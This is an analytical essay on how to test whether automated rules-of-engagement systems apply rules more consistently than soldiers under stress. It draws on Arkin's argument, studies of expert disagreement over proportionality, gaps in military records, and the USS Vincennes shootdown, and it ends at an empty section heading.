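# Auditing automated rules of engagement: what would show that machines apply them more consistently than people under combat stress

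## Rules of engagement and the claim that machines apply them more steadily

Rules of engagement are the orders that set out when, where, against whom and with what authority a military may use force. They apply to a soldier at a checkpoint, a ship's captain watching an unidentified aircraft, and a pilot flying a drone from another continent. People do not always follow them, and the usual explanations include fear, exhaustion and anger. Since the 2000s, some engineers and officers have concluded that software could apply the rules more steadily than people can because it has none of these states.

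Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the best-known case that machines apply rules of engagement more steadily than people do. Testing this claim first requires knowing what the rules contain, because some are close to arithmetic while others require a judgement about what a stranger is about to do. The kind of software the claim is about also matters a good deal.

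### What the rules contain

Much of the public detail about rules of engagement comes from the United States. Its standing rules date from June 2005, and the Department of Defense (2023) released a partly censored copy after a freedom-of-information request. The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference work for military lawyers, explains the same rules more fully.

Self-defence is at the core of the rules of engagement. A unit commander always keeps the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property that the orders designate. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of these. Force that impedes the forces' mission is also a hostile act, and the threat of such force is also hostile intent.

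The hardest term to apply is "imminent". The *Operational Law Handbook* says it "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", and people at any level of command may judge whether a threat is imminent from all the facts and circumstances known to them at the time. If a car speeds up as it nears a checkpoint, the driver may be about to attack or may not have seen the signs, and two careful soldiers could reach different answers under this definition. Troops should try to defuse the situation first if time permits, but they are not required to. When they do fire, they may use more force than the threat involved, but no more than a decisive response requires.

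Outside self-defence, once the proper authority declares a group a hostile force, troops may fire on its members because they belong to it, without waiting for a threatening act. The exceptions are members who are surrendering or are unable to fight because of wounds or sickness. Positive identification is then very important. It means reasonable certainty that the person or object being targeted is a legitimate military target.

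The rules also set out who may decide what. The US standing rules are designed to be permissive, so a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a higher authority has reserved it or an approved measure restricts it. Numbered "supplemental measures" adjust this for a given mission. Measures 001 to 099 cover actions that need the defense secretary's approval, and measures 100 to 599 let commanders limit the use of force. Commanders at every level may tighten rules that the secretary has approved if they report the change to their superiors. Few of the lowest-ranking troops read the full text, and an infantry soldier typically gets a much-shortened version on a pocket card.

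### How they differ from the law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict consists of treaties and custom and binds every party to a war. It forbids, for example, attacks on civilians and attacks expected to cause them excessive harm. Rules of engagement are one force's own orders for one mission. They have to stay within the law but can be much stricter, for reasons unrelated to law. The *Operational Law Handbook* gives the example of a government putting certain targets or weapons off limits to influence world opinion or to keep a confrontation from escalating.

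A shot can therefore be lawful and still break the rules. Holding fire can also break them, because although the law of armed conflict seldom requires anyone to fire, an obligation to defend the unit sometimes does. An encounter is one situation in which a person or machine must decide whether to fire. A wrongful shot is firing when the rules forbid it, and a wrongful hold is not firing when the rules require it. Public argument about autonomous weapons is mostly about wrongful shots, but a machine that never fired would commit none of those and would fail to defend its unit.

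Even specialists blur these boundaries. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021) attributes to imprecise definitions in the US rules a mistaken belief, common among soldiers and their lawyers, that self-defence is the legal basis for their use of force. Allies interpret the terms differently. GPPi (2017), a policy institute in Berlin, reports that most European states base self-defence on domestic law and so interpret it very narrowly, which can leave their soldiers unable to respond to ambiguous or indirect threats. In Afghanistan, policy or tactical restrictions often removed the wider authority to act on hostile acts and hostile intent. An American and a German patrol could treat the same car differently and both be right. The claim that machines apply rules more consistently is therefore meaningless unless it specifies which rules and whose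 interpretation of them.

### Three kinds of automated rule set

An automated rule set is software that encodes all or part of the rules of engagement and permits, forbids or starts an engagement. At least three quite different designs fit that description, and evidence about one transfers poorly to the others.

The oldest kind consists of fixed if-then rules, familiar from air and missile defence. The crew sets limits in advance on measures such as speed, height, course and distance, and the system fires or recommends firing when a radar track falls within all of them. A simplified rule might be to engage any object that is closing on the ship faster than a set speed, is below a set height and returns no friendly identification signal. The software does not assess what a pilot intends, because people made the judgements beforehand when they chose the limits. This works where few harmless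 objects resemble the threat. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, treats the rapid response to incoming missiles as a generally accepted battlefield necessity and distinguishes it from the more controversial uses of autonomy.

A checker only allows or blocks shots that a person or a robot's control program proposes. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe one such device, the "ethical governor", as a "bolt-on" component between the robot's control system and the parts that carry out its actions. A checker that can only veto may wrongly block a correct shot or fail to stop a wrongful one, but it cannot start a wrongful shot. It also cannot correct a soldier or robot that should have fired but never proposed to.

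Learned models get their behaviour from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. In principle, such a model could use video, intercepted radio traffic and patrol reports to estimate whether a person shows hostile intent, a question that fixed limits on speed and height handle badly. Reported use is more modest. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas (2026) reported for CNN that tools such as Anthropic's Claude sifted intelligence in the Iran war and flagged potential targets for commanders. Flagging a target is not the same as applying rules of engagement, though it affects which possible targets a commander looks at. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". After an American strike hit an elementary school in Iran in February, some Democrats in Congress asked whether AI was partly to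 blame. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children were killed.

An auditor can read fixed rules and argue about them. The same is largely true of a checker, although its results are only as accurate as the description of the scene it receives from other software. A learned model may have no rule to read, so the evidence has to come from how it behaves.

### Arkin's argument

*The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, an article Arkin drew mainly from his 2009 book, gives a short version of the argument. Arkin claims that machines could behave more ethically than soldiers, by which he chiefly means that they could comply better with the laws of war. This claim goes beyond steadiness, since a machine could be perfectly steady and wrong every time.

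He starts from the premise that people break the rules under stress. Part of his evidence is a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about a tenth reported mistreating noncombatants. He also lists explanations from the literature on war crimes, including revenge after heavy losses, weak leadership, frustration, poor training and unclear orders. He concludes that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to follow the laws of war in the horror of battle, even with training.

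The premise seems sound, but the list of causes includes unclear orders and poor training as well as emotions such as revenge and frustration. A machine without anger could still fail in similar ways, through a badly drafted rule or training data that lack the situation at hand. Arkin also cites S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only 15 per cent of a group of American soldiers in the Second World War had fired at enemy positions in an engagement, although 80 per cent had the chance. Historians have since disputed Marshall's figures. If they are even roughly right, though, people sometimes depart from orders by holding fire, and a machine that followed its orders more closely would shoot more often than they do.

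Arkin's next premise is that machines lack what makes people fail. A robot need not protect itself, so he says it can wait when identification is doubtful instead of shooting first and asking questions later. Its designers can leave out emotions that cloud judgement. It need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency under stress to bend new information to fit existing beliefs, which he cites as a likely factor when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He also cites better sensors, faster integration of data from many sources, and the possibility that a robot on the team would report violations by the humans around it.

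Only some of this bears on steadiness. Better sensors would also help a human who had access to their data, and the reporting robot is a proposal for supervising soldiers. The remaining points are about what a machine *need not* have, which is a fair statement about design. A tester still has to find out whether a given system, for example, gets stuck on its first classification of a radar track.

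Arkin concludes from these premises that autonomous systems, while never perfect, can perform more ethically than human soldiers can. This conclusion also requires that the machine can establish the facts the rules depend on. Freedom from fear does not help software that cannot tell a rifle from a shovel. Arkin and colleagues openly assume accurate target discrimination, and they acknowledge that in most situations it was beyond the state of the art when they wrote.

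### An imagined machine and real soldiers

That gap leads to the general objection that the argument compares an imagined machine with real soldiers. The evidence about soldiers is a record of their failings that researchers collected in the middle of a hard war, while the machine is assumed to have the sensors and software its designers hope to build. In his abstract, Arkin bases the hypothesis on "ongoing and foreseen technological advances" and an assessment of how human beings actually perform. Comparing a rested, well-trained soldier with a robot that has a jammed sensor and a coding error would be just as uninformative, because it would bias the comparison in the soldier's favor.

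Arkin mostly makes concessions in his answer. He calls the first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" and writes that it is "too early to tell" whether the venture will succeed. The "daunting problems" he lists include turning the law into a form that machines can use, telling combatants from noncombatants, and making clear who is responsible for what a lethal machine does. He still holds that the machine has to do better than people, not be perfect, and he expects that faster processing, more sensors and networked data will eventually make this possible. That is a decent reason to fund the research, but it is not evidence that any existing system complies better than people do, and Arkin does not present it as such.

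The comparison also depends on which people the machine is compared with. A drone pilot in Nevada is under no more physical threat than a robot. If remote pilots fire fewer wrongful shots than soldiers on the ground, some of the benefit that Arkin expects from autonomy comes from distance alone, and keeping a person at the controls would provide it too. Arkin is wary of that option because of abuses with human operators directly in charge and the "numbed killing" that distance allows. But if distance causes its own errors, fear is only part of the problem. A commander can also order an unmanned vehicle to accept risks that no one would ask of a soldier, so fewer wrongful shots might reflect stricter orders rather than better application of the same orders.

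### Why the question is practical in 2026

In June 2026 Bloomberg News reported that the Pentagon had revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the official procedure US forces use to decide what to fire at. Officials had approved the revision in April without announcing it. The revised doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action, and envisions a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also states that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

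The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas", and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement. It calls for ethical guidelines but leaves them to another document. A presidential memorandum, also from June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its separate policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

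When asked about the revision, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This does not strictly contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing present systems and the doctrine describes future ones. "In the loop" can also be defined broadly or narrowly. Deveraux quotes Joseph Chapa, formerly the US Air Force department's chief officer for responsible AI ethics, as saying that the answer "depends upon where we draw the loop". Under a broad definition, someone who sets a weapon's target list on Monday is in the loop when it fires on Thursday. Auditors would learn more by asking what a person decided in a given encounter, what information they had, and how long they had to decide. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military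 targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics at a Washington hearing in September pressed the issue of time.

The US military is already forming organisations to field such systems. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo of 30 November, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for a new command for unmanned forces to reach initial capability. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes Army plans that include speeding up the fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028.

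Oversight looks thinner. In October the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog, published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects, some at an early stage and not all weapons. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once in the field.

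## Turning the claim into something that can be measured

The claim that machines apply the rules more consistently than people has at least four possible meanings, and a machine may do well under one and badly under another. An auditor has to choose among them before testing, because the choice can decide the result.

### Four meanings of consistency

In its simplest sense, consistency means repeatability, where the same decision-maker makes the same decision when given the same inputs again. Fixed if-then rules achieve this almost automatically, since the same radar track and settings lead to the same output. People don't achieve it as easily, and they are also harder to test because a soldier who remembers an encounter may repeat his earlier answer.

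Suppose a soldier faces the same encounter repeatedly and fires with probability p each time, independently of his earlier decisions. Two decisions disagree if he fires and then holds, or holds and then fires. Each sequence has probability p(1 − p), so the chance of disagreement is 2p(1 − p). If p = 0.2, this is 0.32, so nearly a third of pairs disagree even though he holds fire four times out of five. The chance of disagreement is highest, at 0.5, when p = 0.5, and is zero if he always fires or always holds.

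Agreement between decision-makers is a separate matter, although the same formula covers two people picked at random from a large force. Suppose a fifth of the soldiers always fire in this encounter and the rest always hold. Each soldier is perfectly repeatable, yet two picked at random disagree 32 per cent of the time. If instead every soldier fires at random one time in five, two soldiers still disagree 32 per cent of the time, but so do two decisions by the same soldier. In general, the disagreement rate between soldiers exceeds the rate within them by twice the variance of their individual firing probabilities. A clearer order might help soldiers who each stick to their own reading of the rules, but would do less to reduce random variation. An auditor with only one decision from each soldier cannot tell which problem the force has.

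Copies of a fixed rule set agree when they receive the same inputs. In the field their inputs will often differ, because two ships observe the same aircraft from different angles. Learned models can give different answers even when the input is the same. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), five language models gave advice on a simulated crisis, and each model's answers varied far more than rewording would explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent. The answers varied less when the question concerned a specific incident, possibly because fewer reasonable options remained. Those models are old now, and giving open-ended advice is different from deciding whether to fire or hold, but the result is a reason to test a learned model's repeatability before relying on it.

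Consistency can also mean ignoring irrelevant details. To test this, an auditor changes one detail that shouldn't matter under the rules, such as the colour of a car or the order in which two reports arrive, and checks whether the decision stays the same. Which details are irrelevant depends on the rules and the orders of the day. A car's colour matters, for example, if the patrol has been warned about a white car.

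The meaning of consistency closest to Arkin's argument is that a decision-maker's error rate stays stable from calm to stress. The stress effect is the change in that rate between calm and combat conditions, and experiments are needed to measure its size in people.

A machine that never fired would score perfectly on all four measures, because its decisions and its error rate on a given set of encounters would never change.

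### Steadier and still worse

Suppose that combat raises the human error rate from 4 to 9 per cent of encounters and the machine's from 12 to 13 per cent. The stress effect is five percentage points for people and one for the machine, so the machine is steadier, but it still makes more errors in combat. A machine whose error rate rose from 1 to 7 per cent would have a larger stress effect than people but make fewer errors in both conditions.

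"Less affected by stress" and "better under stress" are different claims that need separate evidence. Arkin's hypothesis requires machines to have a lower error rate than people in combat, but his points about fear and anger are mostly reasons to expect that stress will affect machines less.

A test must also expose both soldiers and machines to difficult combat conditions. Software does not feel fear, but smoke, jamming and a cracked lens degrade the data it receives. If the test exposes soldiers to noise and fatigue but gives the machine clean data, it measures the effect of stress only on the soldiers.

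A single error rate does not distinguish wrongful shots from wrongful holds. If the rules require a hold in 990 of 1,000 encounters and a shot in the other ten, a machine that never fires has an error rate of only 1 per cent, even though it fails every time the unit needs defending. An audit should therefore measure wrongful shots as a share of the encounters in which the rules forbid firing, and wrongful holds as a share of those in which the rules require it.

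A testable version of the claim might then be that, on a stated set of encounters under stated combat conditions, a named version of the rule set has a lower wrongful-shot rate than a stated group of soldiers working under the same rules, and a wrongful-hold rate no higher than theirs. Whether the machine is also steadier matters mainly because a steady error rate in testing makes its field performance easier to predict.

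### Errors that every copy repeats

Even the right error rates can mislead if the machine's errors cluster. In a test of 1,000 encounters, ten of each of 100 kinds, people might make 60 errors at random. If the machine fails every time on five kinds and never on the other 95, it makes 50 errors and has the lower error rate.

Then one of those five kinds becomes common, perhaps because the enemy has noticed the weakness, and makes up 500 of the 1,000 encounters. The machine gets all 500 wrong. The other 500 encounters are spread evenly over 99 kinds, and the machine also gets four of those kinds wrong, which adds about 20 errors. It now makes about 520 errors in total, while people still make about 60. A much smaller shift would also erase the machine's lead: the one kind only has to rise from 10 encounters in 1,000 to a little over 20.

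The machine in this example looks excellent on repeatability and agreement. Two soldiers, each with a 6 per cent chance of error, would disagree in about 11 per cent of encounters. But their disagreement is useful because one soldier can catch the other's mistake, while a second copy of the machine would catch none of the first copy's mistakes. Both soldiers would be wrong in fewer than 4 encounters out of 1,000.

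The example makes people look better than they are by assuming that they err independently. Soldiers who sat through the same bad briefing will tend to make the same mistake. Clustered errors are also easier to fix. An engineer who knows which five kinds of encounter the machine gets wrong can correct the software or keep the machine out of them, but there is no comparable fix for errors that might occur anywhere. It is hard, though, to find those five kinds before the enemy does. An audit should therefore report errors for each kind of encounter, which takes far more trials than measuring one overall rate. It should also recalculate the overall rate for the mix of encounters the force expects and for mixes an enemy could bring about.

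### Who sets the reference answer

Calculating any of these error rates requires a reference answer for each encounter, meaning the decision that the test counts as correct. Whoever sets the reference answers can strongly influence the result. If a developer derives them from the machine's own rule set, people cannot outscore the machine. If they are whatever experienced officers chose, the test will count any improvement the machine makes on those officers' decisions as a mistake, so the machine cannot outscore them.

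The reference answer also has to rest on the information available at the moment of decision, not on hindsight. A soldier who fires at a car that gives every sign of attacking may have followed the US rules even if the car held only a family.

An obvious solution is to have a panel of experts study each encounter without time pressure. This works if the experts agree. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) tested whether experts agree about proportionality, one of the hardest questions in the law of armed conflict. The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if its expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with its military value. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues published the experiment in a law journal as *Unreliable Protection* (2020).

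The participants were 289 academics who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Each read about two wartime attacks, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a relatively small air base. They also read that there was no less deadly way to gain the same advantage. Participants who accepted the target as legitimate could answer that the attack was permissible only if it endangered no civilians, permissible up to a number of civilian deaths that they named, or permissible for almost any number of civilian deaths. They could also decline to answer.

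The table gives each group's median number, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets. Each figure is based on between 66 and 196 people, counting only those who named a number.

| Group | Enemy headquarters | Small air base |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50 to 500) | 50 (15 to 100) |
| Officers | 50 (30 to 200) | 50 (20 to 100) |
| Public | 47.5 (10 to 100) | 40 (12 to 100) |

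If an attack on the headquarters would kill about 125 civilians, roughly half of these academics would allow it and half would forbid it. Two of them picked at random would then disagree about half the time, which is the maximum of 2p(1 − p), where p is the share who would allow the attack.

Statman and colleagues proposed a lenient test of agreement, in which the range spanned by the middle half of the answers should be no greater than the median. When they split the experts by nationality, no group passed for either target. Non-American academics came closest, with a range 1.15 times the median for the headquarters, and American officers were furthest off, at 5.43 times the median for the same target. Answers varied with nationality, but not much with officers' combat experience or academics' field. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* highlights that Israeli officers accepted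 fewer civilian deaths than American officers.

The experts did understand the principle. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public, and on average they allowed more deaths for the more valuable target. The experiment also varied details that should not matter: the order of the two attacks, whether the attack had already happened, and whether the question mentioned a figure of 30 deaths. Mentioning the figure shifted the answers of academics and the public, and the order also affected academics' answers. The researchers found no such effect among officers, but only 99 officers named a number, so the study could have missed a small effect.

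Mordechai Kremnitzer, a legal scholar who replied to the study in the same volume, attributed the disagreement partly to the vagueness of the rule, partly to conflicting moral intuitions and partly to different estimates of what each attack would achieve. Better intelligence might bring the estimates closer together, but it would not resolve the moral differences. The findings also concern planned attacks, so they are not evidence that experts would disagree as widely about a car at a checkpoint, where the dispute is over what the driver intends.

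### What to do when experts disagree

An auditor can label each encounter in one of three ways: the rules require a shot, the rules require a hold, or either decision is acceptable. This is better than dropping every disputed encounter, which would leave only easy cases in the test. Results on proportionality suggest that the labeling is workable, because Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman argue that experts converge when the expected harm is very small or very large for the military value at stake. The only errors are shooting when the rules require a hold and holding when they require a shot. The auditor should also publish the share of encounters labeled "either", since a panel could make any machine look good by giving most encounters that label.

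Who sits on the panel also matters. PsyPost's *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (2026) describes six newer studies of thousands of people in Israel and the United States, in which the number of deaths participants would accept varied with their politics. Kremnitzer suggests bringing together experienced commanders, prosecutors, public defenders and judges, and holding guided trials of different situations to make up for the lack of court rulings. But Statman and colleagues acknowledge that a panel can agree and still be wrong.

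Rules of engagement can provide a clear reference answer where the law does not, because they are orders. If a commander directs that any strike expected to kill more than a certain number of civilians needs a general's approval, the correct decision for a junior officer is clear. A test against that number measures obedience to the order, which is mostly what an audit of rules of engagement is for. But the number may be a bad one, so an auditor should not present the result as proof that the decisions were lawful or humane.

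Amichai Cohen, a law professor who also replied to the study, would look mainly at procedure, including whether the commander gathered the available intelligence, planned to reduce harm, gave a warning where possible and investigated afterwards. An auditor can check each of these without deciding how many deaths are too many. Procedure is a weaker test for a machine, however, because software can complete every step and still misread the scene.

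### Matching a machine to a trusted person

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has instead tried to assess whether an algorithm decides as a particular trusted person would, without assuming that there is a single correct decision. When it announced its In the Moment programme, DARPA (2022) pointed out that two experienced leaders facing the same battlefield situation may choose differently. The programme has mostly studied medical triage, the decision about which casualties to treat first.

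Researchers first measure a person's priorities, such as how far he favours saving the most lives over treating the worst injured. They then adjust an algorithm to match these priorities and calculate an alignment score, which compares the person's pattern of choices with the algorithm's. The programme's manager, Turek (2024), defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to the algorithm.

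The test scenarios have no single right answer. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) labels the options in each triage scenario by the attribute they express, such as high or low risk aversion. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a language model has to choose between an injured thief and a less seriously injured person who tried to stop him. By default it treats the thief first because his injuries are worse, but when instructed to give weight to moral desert, it treats the other patient first. Each answer fits some set of values, so whoever chooses the values the model should follow also chooses the reference answer.

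Early evidence that people trust an algorithm more when it shares their priorities was mixed. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, found no significant link in a first test with 32 medics, nurses and other clinicians. After they revised the scenarios and the algorithms, alignment on saving the most lives predicted trust, but alignment on patients' later quality of life did not clearly do so. Both predicted trust when they rescored the same data with a new method. Because they developed that method after seeing the weak result, the method needs confirmation on new data.

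*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a study of 64 military medical staff by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, gave a clearer result. It reports a correlation of about 0.22 between alignment and trust, which would account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. In forced choices, though, participants preferred the aligned algorithm to an unadjusted one 85 per cent of the time. Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, ran its own trial with the programme's methods in October 2025, but its *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from March 2026, gives no results.

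Cohn and colleagues say their methods could also apply to rules of engagement. An officer who fires too readily might well trust a machine that does the same, and the alignment score would be high. In triage, choosing either patient may be defensible, but rules of engagement make some shots plainly wrong no matter who takes them. Matching a commander's priorities therefore makes sense only when the rules permit both firing and holding fire. In those encounters, the audit should record whose priorities the machine follows and who approved them.

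## What armed forces record about human decisions to fire

Armed forces keep many records of real wars, but mostly for purposes other than measuring human error rates, such as passing on orders, tracking ammunition or answering an accusation. The records tend to show only indirectly why a particular person fired, and decisions not to fire often go unrecorded.

### From the order to the inquiry

An audit starts with the written rules, because a shot can be wrongful only under the rules in force at the time. A pocket card shows what a soldier was supposed to do, but not whether the latest version reached him, how his sergeant explained it, or how much he remembered. The rules also change. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 of its crew. US commanders in the Persian Gulf then received revised rules, which stressed that they did not have to be shot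 at before responding. Such a change can lower the count of wrongful shots even if nobody shoots differently. Hegseth has complained of "stupid rules of engagement", according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, and looser rules would have the same effect on the count today.

Radio and chat logs are the best evidence of what people told each other before a shot, including who asked for permission and who gave it. They omit what people noticed but did not report, and much of what they said to others in the same room. A soldier with two seconds to decide at a checkpoint may not transmit anything until afterwards.

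Video from a drone or a gun camera can sometimes prove that a target was not what the crew believed. But the camera covers a narrow area and usually records no sound, and the footage doesn't show which part of the picture the operator was watching. A reviewer who knows that a child died will also look at the footage differently from someone who saw it live.

Before many planned strikes, staff prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of how many civilians a given weapon is likely to kill or injure at a given place. The estimate is good evidence of the harm a commander was prepared to accept. However, staff prepare it on the assumption that the target has been identified correctly, so they can follow every step even when a school has been listed as a barracks. Troops who fire in sudden self-defence seldom have an estimate.

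After a patrol or flight, the people involved write a mission report. It may be the only record that gives a reason for firing, but by then the author knows the outcome and which reasons the rules accept. "The driver showed hostile intent" repeats the legal test without describing what the driver did. An auditor would learn more from "the car sped up after two warning shots". Even an honest author may misremember what happened.

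Armed forces usually begin a casualty assessment when someone alleges that civilians died, to find out whether the allegation is true. A finding that no civilians died doesn't show that the soldier followed the rules of engagement, because a soldier who breaks them can still miss.

The fullest source is the command investigation, in which an appointed officer collects the logs and video and takes statements from those involved. Commanders mostly order one when something has gone badly wrong, so investigations are a poor sample of ordinary decisions. Outsiders may also see little of the result. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes an inquiry into an attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait in March 2026. The Army briefed the families but did not publish the report, and CBS News obtained a heavily redacted copy of nearly 400 pages.

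### Lost, thin and false records

Some records no longer exist. US Army units are supposed to keep field records, which cover fighting, casualties and intelligence. In 2012 ProPublica and the Seattle Times investigated what had happened to these records. ProPublica's *Lost to History Missing War Records Complicate Benefit Claims by Veterans* reports that Army historians found that at least 15 brigades that served in Iraq between 2003 and 2008, and at least five sent to Afghanistan, had no records on hand. Another 62 units in Iraq and ten in Afghanistan had too few records for an adequate history.

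Part of the cause was confusion over whether the Army or Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, was responsible for keeping records. Some commanders also ordered units to wipe their hard drives before going home, to protect classified material. The Army secretary later conceded in a letter, which ProPublica also reported, that some records of the 1st Armored Division "appear to have gone missing".

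One of the veterans in the investigation, Christopher DeLara, remembered firing at an Iraqi boy who had attacked his convoy, but the Army could find no field record of it. An auditor could not include that encounter in an error rate or determine whether the shot was wrongful. The gaps in the records are much worse for some units and years than others, especially the early years of the Iraq war, so the surviving files are not a random sample of the fighting. Short daily reports of significant events survived separately, but they are far less detailed.

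Other records rest on very little evidence. In December 2021 the New York Times published more than 1,300 US military assessments of alleged civilian deaths from air strikes in Iraq and Syria, which the journalist Azmat Khan had obtained after suing. Assessors often dismissed an allegation because they saw no civilians in the strike video or could not match it to a strike in their logs. They almost never visited the site or interviewed survivors. The military found that mistaken identification of the target played a part in 4 per cent of the cases it accepted, while the newspaper found it was a major factor at 17 per cent of the sites it visited. The two samples differ, so the gap does not precisely measure how far the military undercounted these errors, but the files may omit the cause of an error even when they record the deaths.

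Records can also be false. Australia's Brereton report, published in 2020 after an official inquiry, found credible information that the country's special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan, in 23 incidents. Some soldiers had carried weapons or radios to place beside the bodies, so that the dead would look like legitimate targets in photographs. The file on such a killing might look complete to an auditor, with a photograph and a report that closely follows the rules of engagement. The inquiry also said that none of these killings was a disputable decision made in the heat of battle. They are strong evidence for Arkin's first premise, that people break the rules, but weak evidence that combat stress is the reason.

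Britain's Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan, which the government set up in December 2022 under the judge Charles Haddon-Cave, has been examining similar allegations about night raids by special forces between 2010 and 2013. In evidence that the inquiry released in December 2025, a former senior special forces officer said he had come to doubt the raid reports because units reported more people killed than weapons recovered, and because detainees supposedly kept reaching for hidden guns or grenades after capture. The inquiry had made no findings at that stage, so these are still allegations. The officer's method is still useful to an auditor, because comparing many reports can expose a pattern that no single report would.

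Decisions not to fire are the hardest to find in military records. One exception comes from the Persian Gulf in 1988, where US warships routinely radioed challenges to approaching aircraft. From 2 June to 2 July they issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial ones. These figures survive because investigators compiled them after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner on 3 July. They do not show how many captains came close to firing, or why they held fire. The Vincennes's captain had turned down a recommendation to fire when the airliner was 20 miles away because he lacked electronic evidence that it was a warplane. Investigators would probably never have learned of that decision if he had not fired later.

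### USS Vincennes

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes after the ship first detected the airliner, Captain Will Rogers decided to fire. All 290 people aboard died, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) drew on unusually good records. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the crew's testimony with magnetic tapes from the ship's radar, command and weapons computers, and a Navy specialist called the data "as good as any" his analysts had worked with. The table also includes the first public account, which Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave soon after the shootdown.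 The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later compared that account with Fogarty's findings.

| | Evidence the inquiry collected | What the captain heard from his crew | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing, to about 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | Descending rapidly | 7,000 to 9,000 feet and diving |
| Speed | 383 knots, about 440 mph, when the missiles hit | Increasing | More than 500 mph |
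| Path | Inside a 20-mile-wide air corridor, a little over 3 miles from its centre | Veering off its route into an attack position | Outside its normal corridor |

The crew's first mistake was to identify the airliner as an F-14. Shortly after it took off, an operator picked up a military identification code that Iranian F-14 fighters were known to use, but the airliner was not sending it. The operator had pointed his equipment at the airfield area, and it did not follow the aircraft automatically, so the code may have come from a military plane on the ground. The ship received the code only once or perhaps twice. The airliner was transmitting in a mode that civilian aircraft use, but Iranian warplanes sometimes used it too. One officer suggested that this might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the ship's combat centre questioned the F-14 identification.

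The crew also misjudged whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. When it was between 15 and 12 miles away, the air-defence team member who coordinated information about radar tracks began reporting that it was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. By the end he was shouting. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed the reports on without checking his own screen because, he testified, he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, but investigators could not tell whether they had reached that view independently. The decision to fire came only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

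Fogarty asked for a psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain why the testimony differed so much from the tapes. They arrived after the hearings had closed and suggested that fatigue, stress and tension had affected the coordinator, and that the "scenario fulfillment" Arkin cites might have led him to reject data that did not fit an F-14 on an attack run. General George Crist, who led Central Command, considered this the most reasonable explanation. It is plausible, but it was proposed after the event, and nobody could test whether the same man would have read the display correctly outside combat.

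Crist and Crowe, reviewing the same file, also disagreed about whether the mistake mattered. Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft was close, unresponsive and heading straight for the ship, and could have attacked from its true altitude. The tapes could not resolve this disagreement. Analysts could not extract data from the ship's display system, and even a complete log of the screens would not have shown how much weight Rogers gave each piece of information.

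Software reading the radar data directly would not have made the altitude mistake. But Crowe argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and that Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If he was right, such software could still have shot down the airliner under the same orders.

The official verdict was that Rogers acted correctly on the information he had. Crowe wrote that "given what was in his mind at the time", no other course was prudent or responsible. The Navy disciplined nobody, but it planned to change its displays and introduce psychological testing for operators. An auditor who used the findings of official inquiries as reference answers would therefore score the shootdown of Flight 655 as correct.

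### Kabul and the Red Sea

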